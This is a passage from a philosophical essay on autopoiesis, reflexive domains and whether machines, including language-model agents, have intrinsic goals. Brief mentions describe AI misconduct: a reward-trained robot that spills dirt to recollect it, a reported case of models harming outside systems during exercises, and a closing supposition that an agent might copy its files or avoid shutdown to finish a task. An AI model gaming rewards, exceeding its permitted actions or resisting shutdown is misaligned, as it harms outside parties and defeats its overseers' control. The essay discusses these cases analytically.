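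The proof that every operation in such a domain has a fixed point takes only a few lines. Write xy for the result of applying x to y, and let brackets have their usual mathematical meaning. Take any operation F, and define a new operation G by

Gx = F(xx).

In words, G applies x to itself and then applies F to the result. Since G is a member of the domain, it can also act on itself. Putting G in place of x gives

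GG = F(GG).

So F leaves GG unchanged. If F is "not", then GG equals its own negation, which is the property Varela had assumed for □.

This result is elegant, but it moves the assumption into the reflexive domain instead of removing it. In a domain that contained only true and false, "not" would have no fixed point, so anyone who accepts a reflexive domain with negation has already allowed for something besides true and false. Kauffman acknowledges a related difficulty in *Reflexivity and Eigenform*. He is not satisfied with starting from reflexivity, because one must first posit the objects and processes that make up the domain. His construction shows that self-negating states follow from the more general principle that operations can act on themselves, but it does not show that cells form a reflexive domain.

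### From formulas to cells

Maturana had doubts about the word "self-reference". In his introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), he recalls dividing systems into "self-referred" ones, which an observer can characterize only by referring to the systems themselves, and "allo-referred" ones, which an observer can characterize only by referring to a context. He did not find this fully satisfactory and wanted a description that relied only on relations between neighboring components. In a later recollection that Rubin and colleagues quote, he explains that talk of self-reference makes the parts of a system subordinate to the whole, although the whole is only the result of what the parts do.

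The 1974 computer model shows what he meant. Its rules cover only particles and their neighbors, yet a ring forms. The equation f = (f), by contrast, starts with the whole, f, and describes how it relates to itself. It leaves out how any parts could produce f, which a theory of self-production has to explain.

Rubin and colleagues make a similar criticism of Varela's calculus. They think it strengthened his account of the observer formally but lacked the physical, causal grounding a natural system would need. Some things also fit the formulas without producing themselves. A computer can run "replace f by not f" forever, and a pocket calculator can repeat 1 + 1/x until it reaches about 1.618. But the computer did not make its own chips, and running the formula does not recharge the calculator's battery. In both cases the circularity is only in the values, each computed from the last, and the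 operation does not produce the machine that performs it. Even if a computer could capture everything about a living organization, which is a separate question, running these formulas would not be enough to make it autonomous in Varela's sense.

A self-referring scheme can still be informative about physical things if each symbol stands for an identifiable part. The mathematician John von Neumann described a universal builder, B, that reads a description x, builds the corresponding object X, and attaches a copy of the description. Kauffman writes this as

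B, x → B, x; X, x.

If the builder receives its own description, b, the result is

B, b → B, b; B, b.

There are now two builders, each with a description of itself. A biologist can ask which molecules in a cell do the building, which carry the description and what copies it, and then test the answers. It is much less clear what in a cell would correspond to f, or to the brackets around it. But von Neumann's scheme is about reproduction, which Varela and his colleagues had excluded from their definition of life. Varela later said that a von Neumann machine was not an appropriate way to characterize living systems.

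The formulas also differ from organisms in that the operation in f = (f) or x = 1 + 1/x never changes. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) emphasizes that living systems use self-reference to modify themselves, including the rules that govern their behavior. A fertilized cell develops into an animal with nerves and muscles, which can do things the first cell could not. In a model of this development, the system would have to produce and alter its own operations. Kauffman's reflexive domains come closer to this than Varela's calculus because they treat operations as members and allow new ones to be added, but they contain no chemistry and nothing in them wears out.

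## What the theory implies for goals and agency in machines

In 1979 Varela held that purpose is not part of the organization of anything, whether a cell or a machine. He writes that purposes and aims "are not features of the organization of any machine (allo- or autopoietic)" (p. 64, quoted in Whitaker). They belong to how people describe a system when considering it in a wider context. Someone who had never seen a bottle could describe every part and movement of a corkscrew without learning what it is for.

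Varela still thought talk of purpose was useful because it shortens explanations (p. 11). A mechanic who says a pump is for draining cellars helps the listener imagine how its parts fit together. In a 1980 paper, Maturana and Guiloff treated problem solving similarly, arguing that an observer decides that a maze is a problem for a rat, while the rat's structure and history determine how it acts.

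On this view, a cell differs from a car factory because it maintains its own identity instead of getting it from an observer (pp. 15–16). By the 1979 book's standard, neither organisms nor machines have goals of their own, so the book does not support the claim that only organisms do. Anyone who attributes that claim to Varela is relying on his later work.

### How Varela came to accept intrinsic purpose

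Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, was still cautious about teleology, or explanation by purposes. His example is a bacterium that swims toward a higher concentration of sucrose. Sucrose is food only for something whose metabolism can use it to keep going. Varela therefore distinguished the *environment*, the physical surroundings as an observer measures them, from the organism's *world*, those surroundings as they bear on its continued existence. When part of the cell's self-production breaks down, the cell acts on what is missing so that it can maintain its identity. But he added that "no teleology is implied in this 'so that'".

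Varela dropped this disclaimer in *Life after Kant* (2002), a paper he wrote with Andreas Weber that appeared the year after Varela's death. Weber and Varela argue that organisms really do have purposes. They start from Immanuel Kant's distinction between two kinds of purpose. One is the use one thing has for another, as when a river serves for navigation. The other is the purpose within an organism, where each part exists through the others and for them, as when a tree grows leaves and the leaves feed the tree. Kant called an organism a "natural purpose" because it is both cause and effect of itself, but he thought this might only be how human minds have to judge organisms.

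Weber and Varela give two reasons for thinking that organisms have purposes of their own. The first is that autopoiesis explains scientifically how a thing can be its own cause and effect, an explanation Kant had not thought possible. The second, which they take from the philosopher Hans Jonas, is that people know purpose first-hand, as living bodies that strive to continue, and can recognize the same striving in other organisms. On their account, even a cell has the basic purpose of maintaining its identity, which gives rise to a second purpose, making sense of its surroundings as things to approach or avoid. They hold that an artifact has only an external purpose, given by the people who make or use it.

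They claim too much when they write that "self-production is already and inevitably a self-affirmation". A biochemist can measure whether a cell rebuilds its membrane, but "affirmation" is a word from human experience. A person's own wish to live is good evidence about people, fair evidence about dogs and weak evidence about bacteria. One can still claim, more modestly, that self-maintenance sets a standard by which things go well or badly for the cell, regardless of what an observer wants. By that standard, sucrose is good for the cell because it helps the cell continue, and poison is bad because it stops it. This claim does not require the cell to feel anything, and it is enough for the later argument about machines.

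### Why self-production is not enough for agency

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo pointed out that a system either produces itself or does not. Self-production therefore distinguishes life from death, but not better from worse situations that the system survives.

Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. One cell has 40 units and is losing 5 a minute, while another has 20 and is gaining 5 a minute. Both are alive and producing themselves, but the first will die in about six minutes unless something changes. The definition of autopoiesis doesn't require the first cell to respond before then.

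Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's capacity to regulate its states and its relation to its environment according to the limits of its viability. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that bring it closer to those limits from changes that take it further away, and counters the first kind. Swimming bacteria do this by changing direction more often when the sugar around them is getting scarcer.

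He thinks agency needs adaptivity because an agent acts by a standard, and its actions can succeed or fail by degrees. The ring in the 1974 computer model lacks adaptivity. Its repairs depend on chance, and no rule makes it produce more links when it is close to falling apart, so it persists without acting in order to persist.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) connects closure with anticipation. It uses Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself and its environment, so its present behavior depends on the future states it predicts. But prediction cannot be sufficient for intrinsic purpose, because a chess program compares future positions before it moves even though its continued existence does not depend on winning.

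### The argument, tested on three machines

Later writers have used these ideas to argue that artificial intelligence has no goals of its own. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has intrinsic goals only if it maintains itself and regulates itself in doing so.
2. Present AI systems do not maintain themselves in this way.
3. Present AI systems therefore have no intrinsic goals, and the goals they pursue are ones that people assigned to them.

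The first premise combines Weber and Varela's view with Di Paolo's. The second applies the theory to present systems, which were built long after Varela died. The conclusion also needs a further assumption, that every goal is either intrinsic or assigned.

In 1943 Wiener and his colleagues redefined purpose as goal-directed behavior that works through a feedback loop, and by that definition a thermostat has a purpose. Weber and Varela's account also requires a standard that comes from the system's own self-maintenance. A thermostat clearly lacks one, because if the room falls to 12 degrees, the people in it are cold but the thermostat is no closer to breaking down.

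A program trained by reward is a harder case. Its designers write a rule that scores its actions, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Suppose the program controls a simulated animal that loses energy as it moves, and the simulation deletes the animal when its energy reaches zero. The program may learn to seek food as the energy runs low, which looks like adaptivity. But the limit is a line of code that a designer could reverse, so that the animal "dies" from having too much energy, and the computer would run just as well. A bacterium's limits follow from the chemistry that keeps it going, so nobody could reverse them without changing the bacterium itself.

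Reward training also shows why the conclusion needs correcting, because it can produce unintended goals that are neither intrinsic in Weber and Varela's sense nor assigned in the ordinary sense. If designers reward a cleaning robot for each piece of dirt it picks up, it may learn to tip the dirt out and collect it again. Nobody assigned it the goal of spilling dirt, and it does not need to spill dirt to exist.

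The third machine is a current language-model agent. A user asks it to fix a bug in a large program. The surrounding software passes the request to the model, which writes a command. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. By repeating this cycle, an agent can complete work that would take a skilled programmer a day.

Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that these systems are more than fixed input-output devices. Models change their behavior within a conversation, agents act and observe the results, stored memories affect later sessions, and training on human feedback gives models stable tendencies that may look like goals. Rubin and colleagues still call these features "engineered approximations of closure". The loops circulate information but do not rebuild the chips, the power supply or the training procedure that make them possible.

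This reply works only if closure requires a system to produce what sustains it. The looser reading, which admits the nervous system, requires only that one change lead to another. On that reading, an agent may be closed for as long as it runs, and so may a thermostat. Denying intrinsic goals to machines therefore requires the stricter reading, and an animal's goals must then be attributed to its whole living body rather than to its nerve activity alone. Weber and Varela are unclear on this point. They say that a multicellular animal inherits its autonomy through its "neural identity", and leave the details to other works.

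The second premise could also become false. A future agent could earn money, rent computers, copy itself to new ones when old ones fail, and spend more cautiously as its balance falls. It would then regulate some of the conditions it needs to keep running, as an adaptive system does. It would still fall short of closure, though by less than present agents do, because other people would make its chips. Organisms depend on outside supplies too, but in Rosen's terms a chip is more like an enzyme, which a closed system has to make, than like food, which it can take in.

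### Disagreement about language models

Di Paolo, Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency in 2009. The system must make itself a distinct individual, it must act by its own norms, and it must be the source of its interactions with the environment instead of just reacting (*interactional asymmetry*). Barandiaran and Almendros apply all three to language models in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024). They find that the models do not produce themselves as individuals, and that the standards the models meet come from outside, through training.

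The third condition gives a more mixed result. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so the model partly creates the situation to which it responds. Agent software increases this effect, for example by having the model write a plan and later follow it. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this moves the models some way toward being the source of their actions, but hold that the models are still not genuine agents because they lack individuality and norms.

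*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly describes what agents do as "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". An agent may work for hours without anyone watching, but people designed the workflow, govern it and can end it. The paper also warns that speaking of an agent's intentions can hide who is responsible for its actions. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the company that deployed it is still responsible for the loss.

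*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) agrees that language models lack autonomy in this sense but rejects the idea that they are just another tool. It focuses on human users, whose autonomy may grow or shrink as they interact with a model. One student who argues with a chatbot may get better at defending her views, while another may stop forming her own.

Vieira and Gabora (2026), in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, analyze AI systems as networks whose elements help to produce one another, as in autocatalytic chemistry. They find limited, task-bound forms of this organization but no closure that persists from one context to the next. They also suggest that a model may form a temporary network of this kind when it learns from examples in its prompt. As a next step, they propose making AI systems sensitive to their own inconsistencies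 and more inclined to ask questions. The direction of a system's inquiry could then depend less on its users, but the system would still not maintain the machinery that runs it.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) objects to how philosophers define agency. They usually say that an agent is a system that things can be "up to", and the paper argues that their accounts take human agency as the model and so exclude most animals as well as machines. This objection does not apply to Weber and Varela, whose model is a single cell, but another argument reported in the paper does. Symons and Abumusab argue that any strict threshold for agency gets in the way of understanding how language models affect society. For example, an employer who learns that an AI agent is not autopoietic still knows very little about whether it will stay within its instructions for a whole day.

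### Could anyone build an autonomous system?

In Varela's view, a person could design a cell and the cell could still be autonomous, provided it maintained itself afterward. His *Patterns of Life* grew out of a keynote address for a 1993 conference on artificial life, a field whose aims include building living things to test theories about them. Varela wanted a definition of life general enough to cover cells on other planets and, eventually, cells that people make. He cites chemical work by Luisi's group, which had produced tiny droplets of water, each enclosed in a layer of soap-like molecules and containing a reaction that made more of those molecules.

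Varela had less hope for software, and wrote that simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution". He rejected functionalism, which treats reproducing any property of living things in an artificial system as progress, and predicted that it would fail. He wrote that the paradigm of the digital computer program "will not do for biology, nor for AI". This was wrong as a forecast of what programs could do, although today's neural networks share one feature he favored, many simple units with no central supervisor. The success of these programs does not refute his separate claim about autonomy.

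Rubin and colleagues share his hope for chemistry and recommend work on artificial cells. They also argue that closure is "non-computable". By this they mean that no procedure in which each state follows from the last by a fixed rule can fully describe how a system produces the conditions of its own existence. They allow that computers can simulate aspects of life, and they distinguish three claims:

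- No algorithm can generate the system's behavior.
- No finite set of axioms can completely describe the system.
- Treating the system as an information processor does not explain its meaning, autonomy or agency, even if the predictions are correct.

They attribute the first two mainly to Rosen and the third to Maturana, Varela and their successors. The third is much weaker, and a person can accept it and still believe that a computer could simulate every molecule in a cell.

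The first claim is in dispute. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues published a computable model of Rosen's closure. Rubin and colleagues object that its equations do not represent Rosen's scheme accurately, and that it relies on computations that may never end. They argue that if every computation must end, closure runs into the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved that no single program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

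The second objection is weak. Turing's proof rules out a general test for whether any given program will stop, but it does not prevent a computer from running a program that never stops. The software in a digital clock runs until the battery dies, and each step is computable. Rubin and colleagues grant that computer scientists widely accept the broader notion of computation, and they call their own conclusions provisional. They also point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, does not match laboratory structures perfectly. But one program's errors do not show that no algorithm could do better.

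*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that each reaction in a metabolism may be mechanistic while the closure of those reactions is not. This departs from Varela's 1979 book, which defines autonomous systems as "mechanistic (dynamic) systems" and offers a computer program as a model of one. The paper also draws on a better argument, the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Likewise, even a perfect simulation of a cell would not turn any sugar into membrane. This argument does not depend on whether closure is computable, so people who deny that present AI systems have intrinsic goals can rely on it without settling that question.

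A simulated calculator really does add, because addition occurs wherever the right pattern of operations exists. A simulated storm is not a storm, because it lacks the necessary physical effects. Functionalists think goals are like addition in this respect. Those who follow Weber and Varela think goals are like storms, because a goal depends on something that can actually perish. A machine's achievements can't settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about what those achievements are evidence of.

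### Goals without autonomy

A machine can pursue a goal effectively whether or not the goal is intrinsic. A guided missile is no safer for having no stake in reaching its target. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had harmed real outside systems while pursuing their assigned exercises, and that it had found no evidence of goals beyond them.

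This limits what can be inferred from a system's lack of autonomy. Jaeger (2023) argued that true agency was extremely unlikely to emerge in artificial systems, so discussion of AI should concentrate on the dangers and opportunities of existing narrow systems. Even if he was right about agency in the biological sense, a system without it need not be narrow and can carry out long and varied tasks that its designers did not foresee in detail.

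An assigned goal could produce behavior that looks like self-maintenance. An agent cannot finish a task if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one might copy its files or avoid being shut down. The agent would keep running to serve the task, whereas a bacterium's basic purpose is to stay alive, and finding sugar serves that purpose. The difference might show only once the task was complete, when the agent would have no reason to keep running.
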